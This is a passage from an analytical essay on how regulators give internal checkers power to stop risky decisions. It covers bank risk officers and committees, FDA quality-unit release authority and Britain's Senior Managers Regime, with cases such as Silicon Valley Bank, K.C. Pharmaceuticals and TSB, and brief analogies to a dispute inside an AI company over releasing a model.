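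Two earlier studies that Balasubramanyan and colleagues describe fit this pattern. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose CRO reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. Hines and Peters (2015) concluded that the risk committees financial institutions formed voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 had a largely symbolic effect. The first result gives some support to the Fed's double reporting line, but share returns measure only how shareholders fared, and banks again chose the arrangement themselves.

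CROs may also have quite different jobs. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes some risk functions that wanted to influence major business decisions as experts, and others that wanted to build risk measures into how the bank judged performance. Mikes, a researcher at Harvard Business School, found that risk experts sometimes try to expand their authority and sometimes try to limit it. If a CRO does not want to decide which trades are acceptable, a regulation requiring the post will not make them a decision-maker.

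### How a chief risk officer could increase risk

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, studied an earlier period, when many banks appointed CROs in response to new rules on risk-taking and then greatly expanded their holdings of new, complex derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults. According to a summary by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, the study covers 1995 to 2010 and finds that hiring a CRO led banks to take more risk, as measured by their use of derivatives. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin propose two mechanisms.

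One is the professional agenda of the risk experts. Sociologists have found that compliance staff usually exaggerate the threat of government penalties, because a frightened company gives them a bigger role. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), the abstract of a talk by Dobbin, says that CROs took a different approach, having been trained to maximise risk-adjusted returns, or profit relative to the risk taken. In the American Sociological Association's press release, Pernell explains that CROs wanted to shrink the safety margins banks kept below their limits, since unused room for risk did nothing for shareholders, and saw derivatives as a way to do it.

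A CRO who maximises risk-adjusted returns can approve a trade that increases the bank's risk. Suppose a desk has an expected profit of $8 million and a measured risk of $10 million. A new derivative would raise both figures to $12 million. Profit per dollar of risk would rise from 80 cents to a dollar, so the CRO would approve the trade even though it increases the desk's risk by a fifth. If the bank's model understates the danger of a product with little history, the true increase is larger.

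The other mechanism is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to behave less responsibly afterwards. In the University of Toronto's account of the study, Pernell suggests that appointing a CRO, a second-line role in the three lines model, signalled to first-line managers that somebody else was handling risk, which gave them less reason to police their own behaviour.

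These mechanisms have different implications for how much power a CRO should have. If CROs push the bank toward its limits, giving them more power makes the problem worse. If other managers take less care because the bank has a CRO, which is moral licensing, a weak CRO is the worst kind, because those managers stop checking their own risks and the CRO lacks the power to restrain them. A strong CRO might do enough good to outweigh that carelessness. Moral licensing could therefore help explain why Ellul and Yerramilli found benefits from CRO strength, while the studies of CRO presence found no effect or slight harm.

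The evidence for either mechanism is weaker than the evidence that CROs and derivatives increased together. A bank planning to trade more derivatives has a reason to hire a CRO first, and banks also use derivatives to reduce risk. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found a statistically insignificant increase in derivatives trading at the banks that had to appoint a CRO. With only four banks in the sample, this result doesn't contradict the earlier study or give it much support.

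Thomas Baxter, a former general counsel of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued in *Business Law Today* in 2019 that the rise of risk management might unintentionally diminish banks' legal function. This is a reasonable worry about any mandate, because the law strengthens the officer it names. If that officer takes over work, staff or access to the board from the lawyers, the bank may lose an existing source of objections as it gains a new one. The studies of bank risk above did not measure whether this happens.

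### Wishnick's critique of the Fed

A strong risk committee will still approve dangerous decisions if it shares the aims of the people proposing them. Wishnick argues that this is the main defect in the Fed's rules. Bank shareholders want more risk than is good for the public because others bear part of the harm when a bank fails. Panic can spread to other banks, deposit insurance covers some of the losses, and the Fed often lends to banks in trouble. The problem gets worse as a bank nears failure, because its shareholders have little left to lose. A gamble with a small chance of saving the bank appeals to them even if it will probably increase the eventual losses.

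Congress considered a bill that would have treated poor risk oversight as a problem for shareholders and put the SEC in charge of addressing it. It instead adopted a version meant to protect financial stability and put the Federal Reserve, a banking regulator, in charge. In Wishnick's view, the Fed mostly ignored the difference between these two aims when it wrote the rules.

Wishnick's first complaint is about the committee's function. Regulation YY requires committees to approve policies, receive reports and keep records, but it ties their work to the bank's safety and soundness only for liquidity risk, the danger that a bank can't pay what it owes when it is due. Wishnick read the risk committee charters of the 16 largest banks. Ten did not mention safety, soundness or financial stability as a goal. Four gave the committee a broad responsibility for soundness, and Morgan Stanley's mentioned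 it only in connection with executive pay. The last one referred to the soundness of the bank's "risk culture", which is not quite the same as the soundness of the bank. U.S. Bancorp's charter goes furthest toward settling internal disputes, since it directs the committee to oppose, when necessary, management decisions that could endanger the bank.

What a charter says or omits is weak evidence of what happens in committee meetings. Stulz and colleagues interviewed 19 risk committee chairs, 14 of them at banks, and concluded that the committees actively monitor management. The chairs spoke regularly with their CROs without the chief executive present. They also said that regulatory matters took up about half of their meeting time, which suggests that the Fed and other supervisors have considerable influence on committees beyond the written rules. Wishnick acknowledges this possibility, but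 it is difficult to check because most supervision is confidential.

The chairs reported little disagreement with management over risk policy, averaging 1.7 on a scale where 1 meant never. That average is consistent with both strong committees and committees that approve whatever management proposes, and the chairs are not the best judges of which kind they lead.

Wishnick's second criticism is of the rules on who can serve on the committee. They require the chair to be independent of management, but don't insulate the chair from shareholders' appetite for risk. Requiring an expert may even bring the outlook that Pernell, Jung and Dobbin describe onto the committee, since experienced risk managers learned their trade at firms that focused on shareholder value. The Fed can't do much about how directors reach the board, because Congress gave it no power over nominations and elections, but it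 could still require experience in keeping a bank sound.

Wishnick found that risk committee members at the largest banks receive the same mix of cash and shares as other directors. In 2023, a member of JPMorgan Chase's committee received $100,000 in cash and $250,000 in stock as a director, plus $15,000 in cash for serving on the committee, so more than two-thirds of the total was in stock. The Fed could require these directors to wait years for part of their pay, or to lose it if the bank fails, but it has not.

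His last complaint is that the Fed's actions over risk oversight have targeted institutions, mostly for faulty procedures, even though it can act against individual directors for unsafe or unsound practices. It penalised Citigroup in 2020 and 2024, for example, over failures in risk management and technology. Britain, by contrast, makes named senior bank managers personally accountable for their areas.

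Wishnick presents his proposals as options for the Fed to weigh, and they have drawbacks. Directors who face personal penalties may refuse to serve, and managers may tell a committee less if its members have to pass their concerns to the Fed. The proposals would also help a CRO in a dispute less than a power to block trades would, because they change the committee members' incentives but not the CRO's authority. But a CRO with direct access to the board benefits considerably if the directors share the CRO's concerns.

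### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had a risk committee that appeared strong. According to Wishnick, its members included a former undersecretary of the Treasury and former senior figures from JPMorgan, Accenture and Ernst & Young. In the year before the bank collapsed in March 2023, the committee met far more often than a typical risk committee.

SVB took deposits from technology companies, paid them little or no interest, and bought long-term government bonds. When the Fed raised interest rates in 2022, depositors wanted higher returns and the old bonds lost value. SVB had used derivatives to hedge against rising rates, but its managers closed the hedges during 2022 with the committee's approval. This raised short-term earnings. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, later alleged in a lawsuit that closing the hedges helped the bank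 meet analysts' forecasts.

In April 2022 SVB breached one of its own limits on interest-rate risk. The committee let the bank's risk experts change the specifications of the limit, when it could have ordered managers to reduce the risk. The change removed the breach without reducing the risk. A bank can have honest reasons to revise a bad measure, just as the research staff in the release dispute may be right that a safety test measures the wrong thing. But when a bank revises a measure because it failed the test, somebody needs to ask whether it would have made the same change if it had passed.

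The bank had no CRO for about eight months of 2022, while much of this was happening. Section 252.33 requires a bank to appoint a CRO but sets no deadline for filling a vacancy. Without a CRO, the committee lacks the executive whose job is to bring it bad news, and nobody has the authority to keep arguing with the chief executive. But the vacancy can't explain the whole failure, because warnings still reached the committee.

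Late in the year, the committee also allowed the bank to transfer $294 million to its parent company, the first such payment since 2020, to support possible payouts to shareholders. The bank failed three months later, costing the deposit insurance fund about $16 billion. The FDIC has sued over the conduct of the bank's former leaders, but the Fed brought no enforcement action against SVB or its directors.

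Wishnick sees these decisions as a gamble on behalf of shareholders, and the hedges and the transfer fit that description. The directors might instead have misjudged where interest rates were going. In either case, the committee had the authority, expertise and information to object, but it agreed with management. A mandate can settle a dispute in favour of the risk function only if someone in that function raises an objection.

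### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse's American operations also had a risk committee under the Fed's rules. The rules are less strict for foreign banks, whose committees need only one member without recent ties to the bank's management, and that member does not have to be the chair. In 2021 Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion on a single client, Archegos Capital Management, which invested one wealthy person's fortune. Archegos had built huge positions in equity derivatives with borrowed money, some of it from Credit Suisse.

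The Fed penalised the bank in July 2023, after UBS had taken it over. In its order, the Fed called certain practices unsafe and unsound, including the bank's failure to correct breaches of its own risk rules and to maintain adequate data for managing risk. Like SVB, the bank had not acted on warnings from its internal limits.

The order is less informative about the risk committee. It identified failures by managers whom the committee was supposed to oversee, and Wishnick notes that these were not explicitly the committee's own acts or omissions. It therefore does not establish whether the directors heard about the breaches and tolerated them, as SVB's did, or whether managers did not tell them. A stronger decision right would help if directors tolerated the breaches, but if they were not told, the bank needed a CRO who could get the information and was willing to report it. The penalty came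 two years after the loss and fell on UBS, whose shareholders paid for oversight failures at a bank they had not owned at the time.

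## Quality units in drug manufacturing

In an American drug factory, the production manager cannot lawfully ship a batch of medicine until the quality unit has approved it. This decision right is decades older than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A bank's chief risk officer has no similar power under the Federal Reserve's rules, and can report a dangerous trade but not stop it.

In 1962, Congress amended the drug laws so that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act against a medicine because of how a company made it. The FDA issued its first rules on good manufacturing practice in June 1963, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1996), the government's official journal. A major revision in September 1978 gave the section on quality units its present form. In 1996, the FDA proposed to clarify some of its quality control requirements, but it withdrew the proposal eleven years later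 (Federal Register, 2007).

### What section 211.22 gives the unit

The rule, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, is section 211.22 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its text in the eCFR, the government's online edition, has four short paragraphs.

Paragraph (a) requires a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, closures, part-finished material, packaging, labels and finished drugs. Unlike the bank rules, it gives the unit the power to carry out its duty. The unit also has authority to review production records to make sure that no errors occurred or that any errors were fully investigated. It must also approve or reject drugs that another company makes under contract.

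Paragraph (b) requires that the unit have access to adequate laboratories, which can belong to an outside firm, but the section does not guarantee the unit any staff or budget.

Paragraph (c), which may matter as much as the first, makes the unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that affects the drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. A specification is the written list of test limits that a batch must meet. A production manager who could loosen those limits without the unit's approval would rarely need to overrule the unit about a batch, because fewer batches would fail.

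Under paragraph (d), the firm must put the unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing and follow them. FDA inspectors cite this paragraph more than any other part of the section.

Section 210.3 defines the unit as any person or organisational element that the firm designates to be responsible for quality control. The firm therefore chooses who fills the role that the law requires, and in a very small company that can be one person.

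The quality unit's decision right is by far the strongest of the six elements of its mandate. Section 211.22 does not specify who hears the unit's objections, who appoints and dismisses its head, or how the firm pays that person.

### The argument in 1978

Not all drug makers welcomed this. The 1978 revision, the FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, drew about 2,000 pages of comments from 168 respondents. The FDA answered them in a long preamble, which is still a useful guide to the agency's reasoning.

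Some commenters argued that the rule interfered with management's right to organise the company, and that research scientists and engineers know more than quality staff about formulating a drug or designing a process. The research staff in the dispute over releasing an AI model could make a similar complaint about expertise. In a partial concession, the FDA changed its draft definition so that the unit would "be responsible for" quality control duties rather than "perform" them. Engineers can choose a machine's settings, but the quality unit must make sure that the resulting procedure is appropriate and that people follow it. Production staff can make minor adjustments to equipment without asking each time if the unit has already reviewed the procedure for making them.

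Contract manufacturers wanted to release drugs themselves when a certificate of analysis showed that the batch met its specification. The FDA refused, reasoning that a contractor only performs a service and that the drug's owner should be responsible for its release.

Another commenter had the opposite worry, that the draft rule seemed to let management create a conflict of interest by putting the quality unit under the production department. The FDA replied that nothing in the rule subordinated the unit's authority to anyone, but that the rule did not dictate a firm's structure either. It required only that the unit have "final responsibility for certain actions in the manufacturing process".

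This answer is not entirely satisfying, because the head of quality can apparently report to a plant manager whose bonus depends on output, as long as the plant manager does not make the release decision. The preamble treats quality control and manufacturing as functions that can be independent of each other, but section 211.22 does not use the word "independent".

Other rules are more explicit about independence. ICH Q7, a 2000 international guideline on making active ingredients, calls for a quality unit independent of production. European Union manufacturing rules require the head of quality control to be independent of production, and a separate named individual, the Qualified Person, must certify each batch. The FDA has adopted ICH Q7 as guidance, which does not bind American manufacturers as section 211.22 does.

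### One batch, from test to release

Suppose a plant plans to make 30,000 bottles of eye drops. Before production starts, the quality unit approves a specification and a master record. The specification requires, among other things, that each bottle contain 90 to 110 percent of the labelled amount of the active ingredient. The master record contains the recipe and instructions for every batch.

The ingredients and empty bottles go into quarantine on arrival. The laboratory tests samples, and the quality unit releases the materials for use or rejects them. Operators then mix and fill the drops, entering each step in the batch's record as they complete it. When filling ends, the laboratory tests a sample of finished bottles and finds 84 percent of the labelled amount of the active ingredient.

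When a batch fails a test, the firm has to find out why. If the analyst made a demonstrable mistake, such as preparing the sample wrongly, the laboratory can set the result aside and test again. If the result is right, the rules require the firm to reject the batch. The quality unit therefore cannot lawfully approve a batch that failed, though it can refuse one that passed every test, for instance because the record shows an unexplained stoppage on the filling line.

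The FDA explained in 1978 that a firm may rework rejected material, send it back to the supplier or use it for something else with a different specification, rather than destroy it. These options make a rejection cheaper, and presumably make it easier for a quality manager to insist on one.

Tests on finished bottles provide limited evidence that a batch is sterile. A sterility test uses up the bottle, so a laboratory can test only a few. If one bottle in a thousand were contaminated and the laboratory tested 20, it would have about a 2 percent chance of finding any contamination. Makers of sterile drugs therefore rely heavily on evidence about the process. In a media fill, for example, staff run the filling line with a nutrient broth in place of the drug and then check whether microbes grow in the bottles. A failed media fill gives the quality unit a reason to stop releasing batches even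 if their samples pass sterility tests.

### What stands behind the veto

The quality unit can win an argument with a production manager partly because the firm set the limit for the test before anyone knew the result. The batch record also helps, because if production ships a batch that the quality unit rejected, the record will either lack an approval or contain a false one, and an inspector can find that years later.

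The FDA carried out 1,248 drug quality inspections in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, according to its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. The agency's catalogue contained 5,953 manufacturing sites. The year before, it inspected 24 percent of American sites, 34 percent of Indian sites and 28 percent of Chinese sites, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. At that rate, the FDA would inspect an American site about once every four years on average, but it chooses sites partly by risk, so some wait longer.

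Shipping a drug without the quality unit's approval has severe legal consequences on paper. A drug counts as adulterated, and so is illegal to sell, if its maker did not follow current good manufacturing practice. The FDA does not have to show that the drug itself is defective. If the production manager ships the eye drops without the unit's approval, every bottle is adulterated, including those with no defect.

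Manufacturers argued in the 1970s that the FDA could issue only interpretive rules, which would have left the agency to prove in each court case what good practice required. The FDA answered that Congress had considered and rejected that arrangement in 1962, because it would have led to endless litigation, and that courts had since upheld its power to write binding rules. Binding rules strengthen a quality manager's position inside the firm, because she can tell her chief executive that a practice is illegal rather than only that a court might disapprove of it.

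The FDA usually starts with a warning letter. It can then ask a court to let it seize products or stop production, and it can hold up approval of new drugs that the company wants to make. *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters* (2026), by the regulatory consultants Erin Hartmann and Liz Oestreich, explains that the FDA cannot order a company to recall a drug. The agency therefore has to persuade the company to recall it voluntarily. These measures fall mainly on the firm, and Section 211.22 itself sets no penalty for a manager who overrides the quality unit.

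### Ways around a rejection

A manager who cannot release a failed batch may still be able to retest it until it passes. The cosmetics and skin-product maker Spa De Soleil did this, according to RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers over contamination controls, inadequate investigations*. If a batch has a one-in-three chance of passing each test by luck, five tests will produce at least one pass about 87 percent of the time. The quality unit's veto therefore depends heavily on the rules for investigating failures.

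A company can also loosen a limit that its product has exceeded. In 2024 two batches of an injectable anaesthetic from Amneal Pharmaceuticals exceeded the company's own limit for visible particles, mostly white fibres from the plastic bags. *FDA cites drugmakers and testing lab for CGMP violations* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that Amneal inspected the batches again, wrote a risk assessment that it thought justified releasing them, and kept using the bags under a looser limit. The FDA objected that doctors may inject the drug next to the spinal cord, where fibres could cause serious harm.

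Silicon Valley Bank did much the same with its interest-rate limit. Drug law, however, gives the quality unit control of the specification as well as the batch. This helps only if the unit refuses to loosen the specification. Amneal's limit could not lawfully be loosened without the unit's approval, but if the unit approved, nobody had to overrule it.

Firms sometimes ship products that their quality unit has rejected. Wisconsin Pharmacal filled a batch of spray from several vessels, and its quality unit rejected the containers from one vessel after they failed a test of their contents. The company still shipped about half of the rejected product to customers, according to the FDA's warning letter *Wisconsin Pharmacal Company LLC* (2025). The company called this a procedural error, revised its procedures and retrained its staff. Al-Faruque reports that the FDA found this response inadequate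 because it did not address the weaknesses in the quality unit that had allowed the error.

Production may have overruled the quality unit, but a warehouse mix-up would look the same. The FDA blamed the quality unit itself for failing to withhold the goods. On that view, the unit must keep control of a product after rejecting it.

### K.C. Pharmaceuticals

Two FDA letters to K.C. Pharmaceuticals, an eye drop maker in Pomona, California, show how the agency tries to regulate authority inside a firm and how slow this can be. An inspection in January 2020 had already found inadequate investigations and weak control of microbes, according to a summary of the record in Global Key Solutions' *FDA 483*.

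Inspectors returned in early 2023 and found that K.C. Pharmaceuticals had never completed its investigations of two media fill failures from autumn 2020, and had declared a 2021 failure invalid without adequate scientific justification. Since 2020 the company had also run a filling line commercially without an adequate smoke study, in which staff release visible smoke to see whether clean air flows over the open bottles. The FDA's warning letter that August, *K.C. Pharmaceuticals Inc* (2023), concluded that the company did not let its quality unit use its authority properly "and/or" that the unit had not adequately carried out its duties.

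Three more media fills failed in June, September and November 2024, but K.C. kept making and releasing sterile products. It made commitments to the FDA at a regulatory meeting in January 2025 and had not completed them when inspectors returned a year later. On February 18, 2026, five days after that inspection ended, the company began recalling every commercial product it had made between late March and early November 2024.

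The second warning letter, the FDA's *K.C. Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2026), followed on August 12. In a passage headed "Quality Unit Authority", the FDA concludes from the company's inspection history that the unit is "not able to fully exercise its authority and/or responsibilities", and orders the firm to give it appropriate authority and sufficient resources. According to the letter, K.C. had investigated customer complaints based on which client was involved rather than how serious the complaint was, and its quality unit had let scheduled tests of ageing products lapse. In its reply, the company promised better procedures for escalating problems and an outside consultant to oversee the unit for six months. It also suspended production.

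The "and/or" in both letters is frustrating because it covers two problems with different remedies. If managers overrode a quality unit that wanted to stop production, the unit needs more power. If the unit saw three failed media fills and kept approving batches, it needs different people, or at least more of them. The FDA did not have to decide which had happened, since either is a violation, and it may not have been able to tell. The 2023 wording also shouldn't be read too closely, because it is partly a stock phrase. The FDA used almost exactly the same sentence in 2025 about a testing laboratory, the Chromatography Institute of America.

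Still, the FDA examines individual decisions inside factories and tells chief executives when a particular department is too weak. In the cases above, no provision of the banking rules or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has produced anything quite like this. But the FDA cannot easily specify the remedy. Section 211.22 contains no reporting line for it to enforce and no protection against dismissal, so the chief executive decides what "appropriate authority" means. The FDA asked K.C. for a plan covering the unit's oversight in 2023 and again in 2026.

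### Purolea and procedures nobody had reviewed

A quality unit's authority is also of little use if the unit doesn't understand what it is approving. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic products, including some labelled for shingles and genital herpes. When inspectors visited in October 2025, the firm told them it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records.

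The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated April 2, treats the failure to review AI-generated documents as a violation of section 211.22(c). The inspectors also found that the company had never validated its process by showing that it reliably gave the intended result. Purolea replied that it hadn't known of this requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. If the firm resumes production and uses AI to generate such documents, an authorised human from its quality unit must review and clear them.

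*FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Kalie Richardson, a lawyer who thought the problem was that nobody had checked the AI-drafted documents and nobody at the firm knew enough to notice that they were wrong. She did not think the FDA objected to drafting with AI. Her reading seems right, since the firm also had problems that better software would hardly have fixed. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

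Purolea is an extreme case, and it has stopped making drugs, but the FDA's letter shows how an old rule applies to AI. In the 1978 preamble, the agency allowed engineers, committees or anyone else suitable to write a procedure, as long as the quality unit made sure it was appropriate. The letter lets AI write drafts on the same terms, so people must still approve them, however good they are.

Another firm, Safrel Pharmaceuticals in New Jersey, had authority over its suppliers but did not use it. Safrel sells over-the-counter drugs under its own label. *FDA warns drugmakers in India, China and the US for GMP issues* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Safrel told inspectors no quality unit oversaw its suppliers, packagers and contract manufacturers. One of those manufacturers had failed several FDA inspections. Safrel did not even collect certificates of analysis for the products it received. Collecting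 them would have been the minimum under the arrangement that contractors requested in 1978 and the FDA refused.

### What the citation counts can tell us

FDA investigators often cite drug makers under section 211.22. They list possible violations on a form called a 483, and the FDA publishes yearly counts by section. Paragraph (d), on the unit's written procedures, was the most frequent drug citation in fiscal year 2024, with 184, according to a talk by FDA investigator Simone Pitts reported in *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports* (Eglovitch, 2026). Failure to investigate discrepancies was second, with 116.

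GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations* lists 243 citations under paragraph (d) in 2025, out of 2,837 drug citations. That is 32 percent more than in 2024, but most of the increase probably came from more inspections. The FDA counted 972 drug quality inspections in 2024 and 1,248 in 2025, a rise of 28 percent. If the two series cover about the same visits, there was roughly one paragraph (d) citation for every five inspections in both years.

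Section 211.22 is even more prominent in warning letters, which the FDA reserves for serious cases. Hartmann and Oestreich found it in 62 of the 135 letters (46 percent) that followed an inspection in 2025, more than any other provision. The share rises to 52 percent without the 16 letters that concerned clinical trials rather than factories.

The 243 citations under paragraph (d) are for missing procedures and procedures that nobody followed, so they are a poor measure of how often quality managers were overruled. The FDA has a separate citation under paragraph (a) for a unit without enough power. A company record on RegDataLab, a site that compiles inspection data, labels it "Authority lacking to review records, investigate errors". Paragraph (a) is not among the ten most cited provisions in the GMP Insiders ranking, whose tenth entry had 44 citations, so inspectors cited it at most 44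 times.

That could mean that firms seldom deny the unit its authority, but it could equally mean that inspectors find it easier to prove that a document is missing than that somebody pressured the head of quality in an informal conversation. Published audit fees have the same weakness when used as evidence of who really decided.

The counts also don't show how common violations are across the industry. The FDA picks some sites because it expects problems there. According to the FDA's *Inspection Observations*, the published figures leave out forms that investigators prepare by hand, and each entry records an investigator's judgement that the firm may have broken a rule. Investigators can also easily add the section to almost any other finding. If a contaminated batch reaches customers, for example, the quality unit has failed to stop it.

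The counts show that inspectors check whether the unit does its job, and that after nearly half a century many firms still can't produce and follow a written description of that job. Pitts said the most common citations have stayed mostly the same over the years.

### Cidra

The best-known case of a company disregarding a quality manager involves GlaxoSmithKline's factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico. In July 2002 the FDA sent a warning letter about the plant, and the company sent a team to help fix the problems. Cheryl Eckard, a manager in GlaxoSmithKline's global quality organisation, was one of the team's leaders. According to the lawsuit she later filed, she found serious problems, including different drugs mixed in the same bottles, and urged the company to stop shipping and tell the FDA. Her superiors did not do so, and she lost her job in May 2003.

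Eckard took her account to the FDA and in 2004 sued on the government's behalf under a law that gives whistleblowers part of any money recovered. Federal marshals seized stocks of two of the plant's drugs, Paxil CR and Avandamet, in March 2005. The plant closed in 2009. In October 2010 the Department of Justice announced that a GlaxoSmithKline subsidiary would plead guilty to distributing adulterated drugs. The settlement was $750 million, of which $150 million was criminal and $600 million civil. Eckard's share was about $96 million.

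Section 211.22 was in force throughout, but it did not help the quality manager much. She worked for the corporate quality organisation, and the decision on each batch belonged to the plant's own quality unit. She could advise and warn, so her role was closer to that of a bank's chief risk officer than to that of the person who signs the release. Her case shows that a plant can have a quality unit with full legal authority and still ship drugs that another quality manager in the same company thinks it should not. This is arguably worse than a company being able to lawfully override the unit, which her case does not show.

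The adulteration rule was the basis of the guilty plea, but the penalty came seven years after Eckard's dismissal, and she had a financial incentive to go to the government only because of a whistleblower law. A quality manager deciding whether to object would be unwise to count on either a penalty or a reward.

### Does an independent unit make better drugs?

Every drug manufacturer must have a quality unit, so there is no obvious comparison group for studying whether drugs are safer where the unit is more independent of production. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could study the equivalent question about banks more easily because some banks had no risk committee.

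Researchers could instead compare strong quality units with weak ones, as Ellul and Yerramilli did for banks' risk functions. They would need to know whom the head of quality reports to, how often she rejects a batch, and what happens when she does. Firms don't normally publish this information. As with banks, firms that choose strong units may already be more careful, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of the units themselves.

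We can't learn much about either the drugs or the quality units from one year's change in national defect reports, which companies file themselves. Manufacturers sent the FDA 4,059 initial alerts about quality problems in approved drugs in 2025, slightly more than the year before, while reports of contamination and sterility problems fell by 20 percent. Citations of the quality unit per inspection hardly changed.

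Peter Baker, a former FDA investigator who now runs a consulting firm, told the conference where Pitts spoke that mature quality management improves the product and raises profits. He wanted companies to see quality as a partner in the business "instead of a roadblock". He may be right over the long run, though he sells advice on the subject. When a batch fails, the quality unit is supposed to block it, and section 211.22 gives it the authority to do so whether or not the production manager sees it as a partner.

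## Laws that hold a named individual responsible

In 2013 a British parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame for failures around the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. A mandate that names a committee or a unit allows this, because each member can blame the others. The commission wanted the law to name people, arguing that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Parliament agreed, and the Senior Managers Regime has applied to British banks since March 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, runs the regime jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave. This history comes from the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020).

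### A name for every responsibility

A senior manager under the regime holds a defined function, such as chief executive, chief risk officer, head of a large business line or chair of the board's risk committee. Each has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person answers for. The PRA's guidance to banks, *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2018), objects to statements that read like generic job descriptions and suggests up to 300 words on each responsibility. Two managers may share a responsibility, but each is then accountable for all of it.

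The bank combines the statements in a management responsibilities map, which also shows reporting lines and the decisions the board keeps for itself. The map must be clear and complete. Regulators prescribe a list of responsibilities the bank must assign to someone, and any business area not on the list must also be included in a manager's statement. In principle, this lets a supervisor identify the person responsible for any activity in the bank.

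The duty of responsibility attaches a penalty to the name. A senior manager is guilty of misconduct if four conditions hold:

- The person was a senior manager at the time.
- The bank broke a regulatory requirement.
- The person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
- The person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid it.

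The regulator has to prove all four, and the PRA says it does not intend to judge with hindsight. The regulator's evidence can include the statements, the map, minutes, emails and recordings of phone calls.

The British regime treats the chief risk officer (CRO) role as a separate function. The chair of the risk committee is personally responsible for the independence of the risk function, including the CRO's. The European banking directive behind this requirement also bars a bank from removing its head of risk without the board's prior approval. The Federal Reserve's rules give American CROs no such protection. The British regime does not let the CRO block a trade.

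A law that holds a named individual responsible changes what each side in a dispute risks. In one of the PRA's hypothetical cases, a business unit repeatedly breaches its risk limits and then suffers a major loss. The regulator would look first at the head of that unit and at the CRO. If the board had been told of the breaches, the regulator might also ask what the directors did about them. In another case, a chief executive suppresses doubts about a risky lending strategy so that the board will approve it. The regulator would probably pursue the executives rather than the directors they misled.

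Under a similar law, the company in the release dispute would have to record in advance who answers for releasing a model. If that is the head of product, the head of safety can't stop a release, but she can object in writing, and the head of product then has to consider how the objection would look to an investigator. The head of safety has reason to object because she answers for the testing and may need to show that she raised the problem. However, the company writes the statements itself, and it could make the head of safety responsible for releases without giving her the power to refuse one.

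### TSB's chief information officer

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, rented its computer systems from its former parent, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new platform that Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known as SABIS, would build. The statement of responsibilities for Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, included designing and managing the migration. TSB's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause instability.

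TSB switched systems over a weekend in April 2018. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking all suffered failures. The disruption reached all 550 branches, and some problems lasted for months.

About two weeks earlier, SABIS had sent a letter saying it was confident that the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter relied partly on confirmations from SABIS's own suppliers, several of which described good intentions more than completed work. In the memo recommending the switch, Abarca wrote that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its letter. He did not attach the letter, and the board's papers did not include it. He did not check whether SABIS had critically examined its suppliers' confirmations.

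The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) fined him £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled early. The bank had paid £18.9 million four months earlier. The PRA relied on a conduct rule rather than the duty of responsibility. The rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with the rules, and the central question under both provisions is much the same.

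The case shows how useful a statement of responsibilities is after a failure, since nobody had to work out whose project the migration was. It gives less reason to expect that such a statement will prevent failures. TSB had named an owner for almost exactly the risk that materialised, and he still relied on the letter even though he could be personally penalised. A head of safety would be making a similar mistake if she didn't check what outside evaluators had tested before assuring her board that they had cleared a model.

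### The regulator's evaluation

The PRA surveyed a sample of 140 firms for its 2020 evaluation. Of the senior managers who answered, 94 percent thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96 percent of the firms. About 70 percent of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the roughly 120 firms that replied were less than a tenth of the 1,500 that the PRA regulates. Still, 120 replies from a balanced sample can be quite informative. The bigger problem is probably that the PRA was asking firms it supervises whether its own rules worked, and the PRA itself urged caution for this reason. An outside survey of bank employees found more modest results. In 2016, 58 percent agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and 66 percent agreed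 in 2019. That survey covered a widening set of firms and had no comparison group, so the regime may not have caused the rise.

The records of what firms and regulators did are harder to interpret. Banks and insurers must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers, a number it called modest. Senior managers held some 7,850 posts, so this was about one notice a year for every 2,200 posts. Either senior managers behaved extremely well or firms were reluctant to report their own leaders. Firms also cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the figures did not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent.

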